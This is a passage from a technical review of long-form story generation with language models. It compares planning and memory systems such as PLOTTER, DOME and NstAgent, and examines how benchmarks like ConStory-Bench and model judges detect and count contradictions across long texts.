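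Early evidence on whether static or dynamic planning works better is mixed. Yao and colleagues got better results from static planning, but *MEGATRON-CNTRL* (2020) reports less repetition with dynamic planning, at 20.0 against 23.9 on its measure. In that system, dynamic planning also retrieved background knowledge for each sentence. Without this knowledge, the scores were 23.6 and 24.0, so most of the advantage seems to have come from the knowledge rather than the timing of the plan. Both experiments used short stories and models that are now very old.

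### Checking a graph of events before writing

Addressing the second weakness means finding mistakes in the plan before the system writes any prose. Representing the plan as a graph, with events as points and the relations between them as arrows, can make this easier. *GraphPlan* (2021) used such a graph to plan a sequence of events, from which the older model GPT-2 wrote a story. Human judges compared these stories with ones GPT-2 wrote from the title alone. They judged the planned stories more logical in 64.6% of comparisons and less logical in 27.1%. The planned stories did not do better on relevance.

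PLOTTER, the system in *Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), plans stories on graphs. GraphPlan did this earlier, though the paper describes PLOTTER as the first. PLOTTER adds repeated checking and repair. It builds one graph of events, with arrows for causes, foreshadowing and suspense, and another of the characters' relationships. Three model-based critics look for problems with theme, character and plot, and an editor adds, removes or changes events in response. In one example, the hero goes straight from defeat to the climax, so the editor inserts scenes in which he accepts his past mistakes, makes peace with his partner and finds a way to rally the crowd.

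An ordinary program then checks each repair against two rules:

- **No causal loops.** Anna can't travel because Ben wrote to her if Ben wrote only because she travelled.
- **No isolated events.** Every event must be reachable from the beginning and must have a path to the ending.

The program rejects any repair that breaks a rule, and it does this without a language model's judgment. But the rules cover only the plot's structure. A graph in which Anna burns the letters in one event and shows them to Ben in a later one can satisfy both rules. One of the critics would have to catch that conflict, and critics can make mistakes.

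PLOTTER stops revising the graph once writing begins. It writes short plans for all the scenes in one call, then writes each scene using a running summary. The revisions therefore address errors in the plan, but PLOTTER relies on the summary to carry forward anything added while writing the scenes.

Gu and colleagues compared PLOTTER with their own versions of Dramatron and DOC on 50 premises. All the systems produced scripts of about 10,000 words. GPT-4.1 judged the storylines and the finished scripts, and a human study agreed closely with its verdicts. These are the results for narrative quality, with ties left out:

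| Model used for writing | PLOTTER compared with | Storyline wins (PLOTTER v. rival) | Script wins (PLOTTER v. rival) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Dramatron | 100% v. 0% | 74% v. 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | DOC | 62% v. 38% | 92% v. 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Dramatron | 42% v. 44% | 48% v. 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DOC | 52% v. 48% | 84% v. 16% |
| Qwen3 | Dramatron | 64% v. 32% | 64% v. 36% |
| Qwen3 | DOC | 70% v. 30% | 78% v. 22% |

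With DeepSeek-R1, PLOTTER did no better than Dramatron, so the benefit of graph planning depends on the model. This may be because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which could let it find some faults in a written plan without using a graph.

Much of PLOTTER's advantage over DOC probably arose after the planning was done. DOC's storylines were competitive with PLOTTER's, especially when R1 was the model, but its scripts lost heavily with every model and were more repetitive.

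PLOTTER's scripts were most varied with a limit of three rounds of revision, which took 171 calls and cost $1.68 per script. With a limit of five rounds, the scripts became more repetitive, and the share of repairs that passed the checks fell from 96% with one round to 83%.

### Do better outlines lead to better texts?

Most studies judge an outline by the text written from it. Song scored outlines and texts separately for seven methods, at the scale of one chapter, several chapters and a whole book. The same DeepSeek model produced and graded both the outlines and the texts. Three of the methods use simple prompting. Of the other four, CogWriter plans in blocks, DOME in five acts and StoryWriter in events, while SuperWriter lists paragraphs with a target length for each.

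| Method | Outline consistency (out of 5) | Text coherence (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SuperWriter | 4.71 | 6.8 |
| CogWriter | 4.26 | 6.2 |
| StoryWriter | 4.24 | 6.8 |
| DOME | 4.08 | 6.4 |
| Draft with self-revision | 3.79 | 6.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 3.68 | 6.3 |
| Plain prompt | 3.39 | 6.7 |

SuperWriter's outlines were far more consistent than the plain prompt's, but its texts were hardly more coherent. Song reports a rank correlation of 0.52 between outline consistency and text coherence, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation calculated from the averages in the table is only about 0.3.

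The experiment is too weak to show that outlines don't matter. Each method's coherence score is an average over nine texts, and individual scores varied much more than the averages in the table. The model extracted its outlines from existing texts, which is a different task from planning a story from a premise. Several methods also ran without important parts, including SuperWriter's revision stage. The outline scores are doubtful too, because CogWriter's outlines rank below those from the plain prompt in a second table in the paper.

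Still, DOC's missing events and its losses to PLOTTER also point to a gap between the plan and the finished text. If Anna burns letters in one chapter and Ben is holding them six chapters later, the story contradicts itself for the reader, even if the letters were never burned in the outline.

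## How are contradictions across a long text found and counted?

The contradiction over Anna's letters is easy to see when the two passages are side by side. Finding such pairs in thousands of stories would take people far too long, so researchers mostly use a *model judge*, a language model that searches a text for errors or grades it. Their counts therefore depend on the quality of both the judge and the stories.

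### ConStory-Bench

Li and colleagues built a benchmark for this purpose, ConStory-Bench. Each of its 2,000 prompts asks for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The 751 generation prompts give only a bare plot idea. The others give the opening of a story, a fairly complete outline, or a fixed beginning and ending.

The benchmark covers 19 types of error in five categories:

| Category | Types of error | Invented example |
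| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements | The ferry crossing takes an hour in one chapter and a day in another. |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, unexplained changes in skill, forgotten abilities | Anna doesn't recognize a boatbuilder she has already met. |
| World-building | Core rules, social norms, geography | The island moves from the north coast to the south. |
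| Facts and details | Appearance, names, numbers | Ben's blue eyes turn green. |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style | The narration slips from "she" to "I". |

The checker uses OpenAI's o4-mini as its judge. The judge scans a story once for each category and extracts suspect passages. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records an explanation, the type of error, and exact quotations with their positions, so a person can check the verdict without rereading the story.

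*Consistency error density* (CED) is the number of detected errors per 10,000 words:

CED = errors / (words / 10,000)

Li and colleagues work through an example with five stories of 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, which contain 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 errors. The total is 6 errors in 32,800 words, or 1.83 per 10,000 words. But their formula for scoring a model averages the stories' separate densities (2.5, 3.0, 1.67, 0 and 0), which gives 1.43. The difference comes mostly from the 800-word story, which has little room for errors but counts as much as each of the others. The researchers therefore also rank stories by words / (1 + errors), which puts a flawless long story ahead of a flawless short one.

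Most of the tested systems, all from 2025 or earlier, had an error density below 2. GPT-5 had the lowest, at 0.113, with errors detected in fewer than one in ten of its stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a density of 0.520, and a few older or smaller models were above 3.

### Where the errors fall

Almost every model made most of its errors in facts and details or in timeline and plot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error densities in these two categories were 0.224 and 0.128, while those in the other three categories added up to 0.064.

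Li and colleagues also recorded how far into the story each fact and its contradiction appeared:

| Type of error | Original fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Dates | 23% | 49% | 30% |
| Memory | 22% | 38% | 25% |
| Numbers | 23% | 41% | 24% |
| Core rules of the world | 24% | 39% | 23% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% |
| Perspective | 14% | 12% | 5% |

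In a 9,000-word story, a gap of 30% is 2,700 words. Most of these systems wrote each story in a single call, so the original fact was still in the model's context when the model contradicted it.

The researchers say the contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but most of the average positions are a little earlier. If two passages were picked at random, the earlier one would fall on average at 33% and the later one at 67%, so the detected contradictions come early by comparison. Either the models made fewer mistakes late in a story, or the checker found fewer of them. The positions are also somewhat unreliable. For geography, the average gap between the two passages is much larger than the gap between their average positions, which suggests that the checker sometimes recorded the later passage as the original fact.

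Errors were more common where the model was less certain what to write. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a model gives "ferry" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "train" 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. In stories by two fairly small Qwen models, average entropy was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest that a writing system could check for consistency whenever entropy rises. This might trigger many needless checks, because names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right. Comparing the passages with errors to correct passages of the same kind would have been more informative.

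The number of detected errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. The correlation was stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.97) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48). The number of pairs of passages that could contradict each other grows faster, roughly quadrupling when a story doubles in length. Detected errors may have grown more slowly because most facts come up again only a few times, however long the story is, or because the checker misses more errors in longer stories.

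### How many errors the checker catches

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports matched a planted error. If it does equally well on natural errors, the true error densities are about 1.6 times the reported ones (0.88 / 0.55).

Two professional web novelists did much worse on the same stories, finding 17% of the errors according to the paper's text, or 14% according to its table. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful reader could find. It does show that quick human reading is a poor standard for judging a checker.

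The 88% may be too high for natural errors. Li and colleagues publish five detections to show what the checker can do, and at least two look like false alarms. In one, a narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has done it for about six years. The checker treated the first statement as meaning ten years on the road, but the statement only puts the start at about 1990, so six years would fit a story set in 1996. In the other, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house and later describes a night when it was full of life, which reads like a memory from before it fell into ruin.

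### Why density seems to fall in longer stories

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, wanted to compare 10,000-word stories with 100,000-word novels. They first had a judge read whole stories by an early version of their own writing system, and counted the errors in two ways. *Instance CED* counts every contradiction the judge reports. *Subtype CED* counts each of the 19 types at most once per story, so ten mismatched ages add ten to Instance CED but only one to Subtype CED. According to Wan and Chen, the code that Li and colleagues released counts by subtype.

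| Target length (words) | Contradictions per story | Instance CED | Types of error per story | Subtype CED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

Subtype CED fell by 41% from 20,000 to 50,000 words and by another 43% from 50,000 to 100,000. Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in a very long text. However, part of the fall comes from the counting rule. A story can have at most 19 types of error, so even a perfect judge would report a lower subtype density as stories got longer. Instance CED has no such ceiling, so its falls of 26% and 31% over the same ranges are a better guide to how much the judge missed.

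Their solution keeps the amount of text the judge must search for errors roughly constant. A marker in the story shows where the last 10,000 words or so begin. The judge reads everything but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker, and only the words after the marker count toward the density. In a novel of 40 chapters and 100,000 words, the marker comes just before chapter 37. If Anna walks home to her island in chapter 38, contradicting chapter 2, the judge should report it, but it should ignore the same error in chapter 20.

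With this method, the apparent improvement disappeared. Wan and Chen tested two writing methods with two models each, and in all four cases instance CED changed by 7% or less between 20,000 and 50,000 words.

The method covers all of a 10,000-word story but only the ending of a novel, and endings may have more or fewer errors than middles. The exception is abandoned plot elements, which the judge looks for throughout the book. Their count for the entire novel is then divided by the length of only its last few chapters. In stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with Wan and Chen's system, abandoned plot elements made up 15% of the reported errors at 10,000 words and 26% at 100,000. Leaving them out lowered all the densities but did not change which writing method did best overall in the longer stories.

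### Planted contradictions up to 100,000 words apart

The judge still has to connect a passage near the end with a fact that may be 90,000 words earlier. If it missed these distant contradictions, long novels would seem more consistent than they are. Wan and Chen tested the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by inserting 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories of four lengths. The second statement was always in the part the judge had to search. The first came just before that part, halfway back to the beginning, or in the opening chapter.

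The judge found all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category. Distance made no difference, even at about 101,000 words. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge found 93% of contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000, so the result depends on the model.

The test was easy, as Wan and Chen acknowledge. The statements were explicit and conspicuous, and each pair shared a marker that appeared nowhere else in the story, which may have helped the judge link them. The near-perfect score shows that a good judge can find a blatant contradiction in a long text, but not how many subtle ones it misses.

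The test also showed that the judge over-reports contradictions in two ways. When Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that did not conflict, the judge flagged a quarter of them as the type of contradiction under test. It also assigned each real contradiction to about four types on average, which inflates both measures.

### Subtler plot holes

Ahuja and colleagues, in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted errors that are harder to spot. They had a model pick a fact from the first act of a story, for example that Ben cannot swim. The model then rewrote the whole story as if the fact were false, so Ben can swim from the start and later crosses a bay. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, which made a story that contradicts itself, often only by implication. They discarded facts that were trivial or too central to the plot. At least three people checked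 each of about 300 shorter stories, and 70% passed.

The best model matched English majors on the shorter stories and did little better than guessing on the longer ones. Longer reasoning did not help and sometimes made the models worse. A newer judge like DeepSeek-V4-Pro would probably score higher. But even the longer stories averaged under 3% of the length at which DeepSeek-V4-Pro found every planted contradiction, so the subtlety of a contradiction can matter more than the length of the story.

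Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on model-written text. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in model-written summaries of stories than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in model-written modern retellings. The detector makes too many mistakes to give a reliable rate for either human or model text, but its results are reasonable evidence of a difference if it errs about equally on both.

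### Why two studies differ by a factor of five

Li and colleagues report densities mostly below 2. Wan and Chen took their prompts from the same benchmark, but most densities in their main experiments are between about 5 and 10, even though newer models might be expected to do better.

A third study allows a comparison with the same writing model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, a different group from the makers of ConStory-Bench, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write stories in a single call and scored them with the original checker. Wan and Chen also had that model write stories in a single call:

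| Test | Stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Judge | CED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ConWriter* | 12,100 words, one call, 5 generation prompts | o4-mini, original checker | 1.32 |
| Wan and Chen, early test | 20,000 words, early version of their system, 20 prompts | Whole story, no marker | 1.47 (subtype), 1.78 (instance) |
| Wan and Chen, main test | 9,400 words, one call, 100 generation prompts | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marker before the first chapter | 6.23 (subtype), 9.29 (instance) |

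The choice of writing model therefore explains little of the gap. With the same model and the same kind of prompt, the subtype density in the main test is still 4.7 times that in *ConWriter*. This ratio is very rough, because 1.32 corresponds to only about eight errors in five stories. When the same model wrote stories of about 8,100 words from the same five prompts, the checker found no errors.

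The choice of prompts explains a little more. Wan and Chen used only generation prompts, which leave the most for the model to invent. In the full benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a density of 0.80 on these prompts and 0.54 across all prompts. The counting rule matters about as much, since instance CED in the main test is 1.5 times subtype CED.

Most of the gap must come from the judge and its instructions. Wan and Chen showed how much the instructions can matter by running the same judge twice on 20 stories of 10,000 words, once without a marker before the first chapter and once with one. The instructions told the judge to report only errors after the marker, so it could not follow them when the marker was missing. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of reports. Checking the reports by hand, they found that the share of genuine errors had hardly changed, while the share of known errors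 that the judge caught had risen from about 38% to 91%. The original checker's instructions do not have this flaw, so the threefold difference may not apply to that checker.

Repeated reports could also account for much of the gap. If the judge reported each natural error under four types, as it did with the planted errors, a subtype density of 6.23 would mean only about 1.6 separate errors per 10,000 words. Nobody has measured how often the original checker reports the same error more than once, or run both judges on the same stories, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

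A density of 2 in one study therefore cannot be compared with a density of 6 in another to decide which system wrote more consistent stories. Comparisons within a study are safer, because every system has the same judge and instructions, but they can still be biased. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, warns that model judges may prefer longer answers, certain styles, or systems that resemble themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro belongs to the same family as one of the two models whose stories it judged, which is partly why Wan and Chen also tested a model from OpenAI. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) presents *LongJudgeBench*, a test of model judges on several kinds of long text, and concludes that such judging "remains highly challenging".

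### Global errors outside the count

Even a perfect count of these 19 types would leave out some of the global errors described earlier. The checker compares passages in pairs, so it can miss conflicts like the one among the ages of Anna, Ben and Clara. None of the types covers a pattern that builds up through faint signs, such as the tension in Clara's marriage.

The checker does better with abandoned plot elements, such as the stranger's unopened letter, and with effects that lack a cause, such as a solution that nothing in the story prepares for.

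The count also includes some things that aren't errors. If Anna tells her mother that the letters were burned and produces them six chapters later, she may have lied. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a surprise or a deliberately withheld fact from a mistake. Good mysteries depend on both, so a checker might wrongly penalize them.

CED doesn't measure repetition, bad proportion or, as Wan and Chen point out, flattened style. A novel that spends 25 chapters on the voyage and one on the war can still have a CED of zero. Wan and Chen used no human readers, so their results can't show whether people would find the lower-scoring stories more coherent.

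## What must be remembered to keep later chapters consistent?

A fixed outline isn't updated as chapters are written, so if Anna burns the letters in chapter 3, the model writing chapter 9 has to get that fact from the earlier text or a record of it. Most systems use a record, because the earlier text keeps growing. For a 100,000-word novel of 40 equal chapters, a model that reread all the earlier chapters before writing each new one would read nearly two million words in total. A novel twice as long would require four times as much reading.

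Wan and Chen compared several kinds of record in the same study that corrected the error counts for long novels. The costs are for a 10,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the writing step can use | What it keeps | What it can lose | Calls | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolling summary | The main events and situations, in free text | Exact values, and details that seemed minor | 40 | $0.19 |
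| Compressed history (StoryWriter) | A shortened version of earlier events | The same | 26 | $0.07 |
| Knowledge graph (DOME) | Short facts, each with a chapter number | Shades of meaning, and facts that the search misses | 3,501 | $0.76 |
| Narrative state (NstAgent) | Entries on characters, events and open promises | Anything the model didn't record | 68, with the next row | $0.17, with the next row |
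| Earlier text on request (NstAgent) | Every word | Anything the model doesn't look up | | |

### Summaries, histories and graphs

To maintain a rolling summary, the model rewrites it after each chapter, using the old summary and the new chapter. This is incremental updating applied to the model's own novel. Wan and Chen instruct the model to preserve the timeline, relationships and unresolved storylines, and to compress settled matters. They set no word limit.

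*StoryWriter* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several copies of a model with different roles. In Wan and Chen's run, the system plans five to ten events, each with three smaller events. Copies acting as writer and critic then work through them, using a compressed version of the story so far. This kind of record used the fewest resources, but compression can drop details, as rewriting a summary can.

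DOME, the system in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement*, stores separate facts. After each passage, the model turns every sentence into a subject, an action and an object, and adds the chapter number, as in (Anna, burned, letters, 3). Before the next passage, a program looks up entries about the people and things in its part of the outline. The model scores each entry's relevance, and the writing step receives the highest-scoring ones in ordinary language.

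A plan for chapter 9 that mentions Anna and the letters should bring up the entry about the burning, but a plan for chapter 20 in which Anna walks home from the station might not bring up an entry about the ferry and the island. The entries also leave out adverbs and other modifiers, so if Anna nearly burned the letters, the graph could record that she burned them.

The DOME paper reports that 0.56% of entries conflicted with others in the full system, compared with 4.52% without the memory. With the memory and a fixed outline, the share was 0.65%, although those stories were much shorter. DOME's low conflict rate therefore seems to come more from its memory than from its changing outline. However, the version without the memory could draw on at most two rounds of conversation, so the test mainly shows that keeping a record reduces conflicts compared with having almost no earlier context.

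In Wan and Chen's tests, DOME's output had 16.8 contradictions per 10,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 9.2 for the rolling summary and 11.8 for StoryWriter. They ran DOME on only 20 prompts and had to adapt both published systems.

The number of calls DOME makes is also uncertain. Its developers report about 200 for a 7,000-word story, while Li and colleagues, who built ConWriter, counted 16 to 32 for about 12,000 words. Wan and Chen's figure of 3,501 is so much higher that the three groups must have run different versions or counted different things.

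### Facts that hold for a time

A record can mislead if it doesn't show when a fact stopped being true. *FACTTRACK* (2024), a method for story outlines, gives each fact a period in which it holds. It divides the facts about an event into *pre-facts*, which must be true before the event, and *post-facts*, which are true after it. For each new pre-fact, the method takes three steps:

1. It searches backward for the latest pre-fact that matches or contradicts the new one, and starts the new fact's period where that one ended.
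2. It compares the new fact with post-facts from overlapping periods, and reports an error if any of them contradict it.
3. It adds the new fact to the record and adjusts the periods of older facts that match or contradict it.

Suppose only a ferry reaches Anna's island until a bridge opens in chapter 12, and Anna walks home in chapter 20. Her walk requires that people can reach the island on foot. That becomes true in chapter 12, when the ferry stops being the only way there. The periods in which the two facts hold don't overlap, so *FACTTRACK* reports no error. Without the bridge they would overlap, and it would report one. A checker that compared only chapters 2 and 20 would raise a false alarm. But because *FACTTRACK* works on outlines, it would miss the burned letters unless somebody first added that event to the outline.

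### How a birth date changed

One of Wan and Chen's cases shows how a rolling summary can alter a fact. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote a 100,000-word story about a videotape that plants false childhood memories in anyone born after 1990. The characters' birth dates therefore decide who can safely go near it. (Wan and Chen number chapters from 0.)

| Where the date appears | Dr Vale | Daniel |
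| --- | --- | --- |
| Early chapter | 1961 (chapter 13) | March 14, 1994 (chapter 2) |
| Summary before chapter 36 | "approximately 1963" | October 17, 1994 |
| Late chapter | February 6, 1963 (chapter 38) | October 17, 1994 (chapter 36) |

The summary was 4,278 words and had no length limit, so lack of space doesn't explain the changes. The model rewrote the whole summary after every chapter and had to copy dozens of details correctly each time. Once it miscopied a date, no later step had the right one.

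In another story, a magic stone sings in chapters 2 and 3. The summary later describes it as humming and as never having sung for the hero. Chapter 8 then describes the stone as singing for the first time since an earlier episode. A step that reads only the outline and this summary cannot detect the contradiction it introduces.

### NstAgent: a record edited entry by entry

Wan and Chen designed NstAgent to avoid this repeated rewriting. It works as follows:

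1. **Plan.** The model writes a premise of about 300 words and an outline with a title, a description and a target length for each chapter. For longer stories it also writes a synopsis and a plan of the acts. The outline then stays fixed.
2. **Look back.** For each chapter, the model receives the original prompt, the whole outline and the current narrative state, but no earlier chapters. It can open up to three chapters and run up to five keyword searches, each of which returns at most eight short extracts.
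3. **Write.** The model submits the chapter. A program rejects it if its length is more than 20% off target.
4. **Correct.** The model can replace an exact stretch of text in this chapter or an earlier one, up to three times.
5. **Update.** The model submits one set of changes to the state.

The state after chapter t has three parts: characters (Cₜ), past events (Pₜ) and open promises (Fₜ). The update rule is:

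Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁, with new descriptions in place of old ones

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ ∪ {new events}

Fₜ = (Fₜ₋₁ ∪ {new promises}) \ {promises kept in this chapter}

After chapter 3 of Anna's novel, the state might include these entries:

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Characters | Anna: at her mother's house, has read the letters, no longer has them, wants to find Ben |
| Past events | *letters_burned*: Anna burned her father's letters so that her mother would never read them. |
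| Open promises | *tell_ben*: Anna must tell Ben what the letters said. |

By chapter 9, a model with a rolling summary would have rewritten the sentence about the burning five times, while NstAgent keeps it unchanged. A character's description can still drift, because the model rewrites it at each update, but each rewrite affects only that character.

The outline still has Anna show Ben the letters in chapter 9. The model can detect the conflict from the state, and could either have Anna tell Ben about the letters from memory or change chapter 3 so that she hides them. But the update rule has no operation for withdrawing a past event, so if the model changed chapter 3, *letters_burned* would remain in the state unless the model found some way to override it.

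### Tests from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NstAgent with a rolling summary on 100 prompts, or 50 at the greatest length. Both methods used the same outlines. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words, which the judge counted over roughly the last 10,000 words of each story:

| Story length (words) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
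| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent was clearly better at every length. With Luna, NstAgent was better at the three greater lengths, but the two methods did equally well at 10,000 words, probably because a strong model can fit most of what matters from a short story into a summary.

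Wan and Chen say this lead grows steadily with length. The estimates rise from 1.3 at 20,000 words to 2.2 at 100,000, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.4 to 2.1 and 0.9 to 3.5). On the more cautious count, which includes each type of error only once per story, Luna's difference at 100,000 words (4.9 against 5.8) was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

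The list of open promises helped less than one might expect. With Luna at 100,000 words, the density of abandoned plot elements was 1.90 with NstAgent and 1.94 with the summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better, with 0.85 for NstAgent and 1.18 for the summary. With both models, the state still listed about nine open promises on average at the end of the novel. The list makes a forgotten promise easy to find, but the program doesn't require the model to fulfill it before the last chapter.

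The two records also differed in size. In one 100,000-word story by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the final state was about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story. Luna's summary in the videotape story was less than a quarter as long as that state. Some of NstAgent's advantage may therefore come from keeping more information rather than from how it organizes that information.

At 100,000 words, the two methods cost almost the same with DeepSeek-V4-Flash: $1.32 for NstAgent and $1.39 for the summary. The costs are this close because the provider discounts text it has recently processed. Without the discount, NstAgent would cost $2.28 and the summary about $1.64.

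Wan and Chen didn't test the simplest alternative, giving the model all the earlier chapters before each new one. For a 100,000-word novel with one call per chapter, that would take roughly 2.4 to 3.3 million input tokens of story text. NstAgent used 7.5 million, because it resends the outline and state with every tool call. A novel of that length fits easily in a window of a million tokens. A model might overlook facts in so much text, but without this comparison it isn't clear that the state is better than rereading the earlier chapters.

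### Can a record replace the earlier text?

To find out which parts of NstAgent mattered, Wan and Chen removed them one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stories of 20,000 words:

| Version | Record | Access to earlier text | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Error types per 10,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full NstAgent | State | Yes | 8.35 | 5.38 |
| Without the state | None | Yes | 9.40 | 5.90 |
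| Without access to earlier text | State | No | 9.79 | 6.58 |
| Rolling summary | Summary | No | 10.92 | 6.76 |

The version without access also lost the correction tool, but the full system used that tool less than once every two stories, so losing it probably mattered little.

Both the state and access to the earlier text helped. Without the state, the model looked back 53 times per story instead of 31, yet still abandoned more plot elements (0.84 against 0.53). A search for "letters" works only if the model already suspects that something happened to them, and a record can give it a reason to. Without access to the text, confusions over names more than doubled, from 0.22 to 0.48. Details such as names depend on the exact wording of an earlier chapter.

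Wan and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from tracking the state, but their ablation doesn't support this well. The full system had 2.57 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words than the rolling summary, and 1.44 of that difference disappeared when the model lost access to the text. On the more cautious count, access accounted for 1.20 of a difference of 1.38, so without it the organized state was hardly better than a free-text summary. Wan and Chen also point out that Luna rarely searched, but it did open about 28 earlier chapters per 100,000-word story.

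The results therefore suggest that a summary is a poor substitute for its source, and that better organization only partly fixes this. What goes into any record depends on a prediction of what later chapters will need. If the source is still available, a later step can retrieve details that the record left out.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In a horror story Luna wrote with NstAgent, a bishop is called Armitage in the opening chapter and Haldane in chapter 4. Luna then recorded an event under the name Haldane, and every later chapter started from that entry. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the version written with a rolling summary. Wan and Chen chose this pair because, among Luna's 10,000-word stories, it was NstAgent's worst result relative to the summary. Luna could have looked up the name in the opening chapter, but the system does not compare new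 entries with earlier text.

Training might make the entries more reliable. Wan and Chen trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write single chapters with NstAgent. A chapter of acceptable length earned this reward if the model completed all the required steps:

R = ½ × (consistency + quality) / 2 + ½ × accuracy of the state update

Half the reward depends on the notes for later chapters, whereas OpenAI's 2021 experiment did not reward a summary for keeping what later steps would need. With the notes rewarded, contradictions in 10,000-word stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1 per 10,000 words. This was one training run with 20 test prompts, and the reward also covered the prose, so better notes may not be the reason for the improvement.

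### Checking each scene before accepting it

ConWriter adds a check before anything enters the record. It writes scene by scene and keeps two memories. The static memory contains things that should not change, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the style. The dynamic memory contains events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved matters. Before each scene, the system lists three kinds of conditions. For Anna's visit to Ben, they might be:

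- **Required before the scene:** Anna has the letters.
- **Required after it:** Ben knows what their father wrote.
- **Forbidden:** Ben returns to the island, which he should do only in chapter 10.

If the memory includes the burning, the first condition fails before the model writes a word. After the draft, the system adds up violations of the three lists and of general categories such as timeline and style:

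V = V_before + V_after + V_forbidden + V_general

The system accepts the scene only if V is zero. Otherwise the model rewrites the offending sentences and the system checks the scene again. If the scene still fails after a limited number of attempts, the system leaves it out of both the memory and the story. That keeps the mistake out, but the missing scene could leave a later event without a cause.

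Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 prompts at three minimum lengths with the original ConStory-Bench checker, so their densities can't be compared with Wan and Chen's. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and stories of at least 12,000 words, ConWriter's error density was 0.33 (about 8 detected errors in 20 stories) and DOME's was 0.74 (about 18). At this length, ConWriter also had the lowest density of the three methods tested with each of the other two models.

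An ablation at 3,000 words suggests that both remembering and checking help. Removing the dynamic memory raised the error density from 0.13 to 0.75, and removing the checks on conditions raised it to 0.68. However, the 0.13 comes from a single detected error in 20 stories, and the reduced versions wrote stories about twice as long. The full system also uses many more tokens than DOME, about 496,000 per story against 90,000 in a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

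### Does revision repair contradictions or add new ones?

With GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, ConWriter sometimes failed to fix the sentences its checker had identified, or fixed them but missed the required length. GPT-5 didn't reliably finish stories of 6,000 or 12,000 words with ConWriter, so Li and colleagues report its results only for 3,000-word stories. The published averages therefore leave out settings in which repair failed.

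NstAgent provides little evidence about revision, because the models made on average only 0.1 to 2.3 corrections per story with the correction tool, even in novels of 100,000 words. NstAgent's lower error density must come mostly from writing chapters with better information, not from fixing them afterwards.

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a more systematic revision loop for reports based on existing documents. The model writes each section with a note on the previous section and a running summary of the report. A checker then splits the section into single claims and looks for support for each one in the source documents. If fewer than 80% of the claims have support, the model rewrites only the unsupported sentences, for up to three rounds.

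This can remove unsupported claims, but the checker doesn't compare one section with another. If two source documents give different sales figures for the same year, section 2 could use one and section 8 the other. The report would then contradict itself even though each claim has support.

The older experiments are no more encouraging. Re3's editing stage had no measurable effect, and the final rewrite in Kim and Kim's drama test made the summaries easier to read but no more accurate.

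None of these studies counted the contradictions in a finished novel before and after a complete revision, so the net effect is unknown. Revision could also add errors. If a model changes chapter 3 so that Anna hides the letters instead of burning them, it also has to change the scene in chapter 4 where her mother finds the ashes, and every later mention of the fire. A reviser that sees only chapters 3 and 9 would fix one contradiction and create several others.

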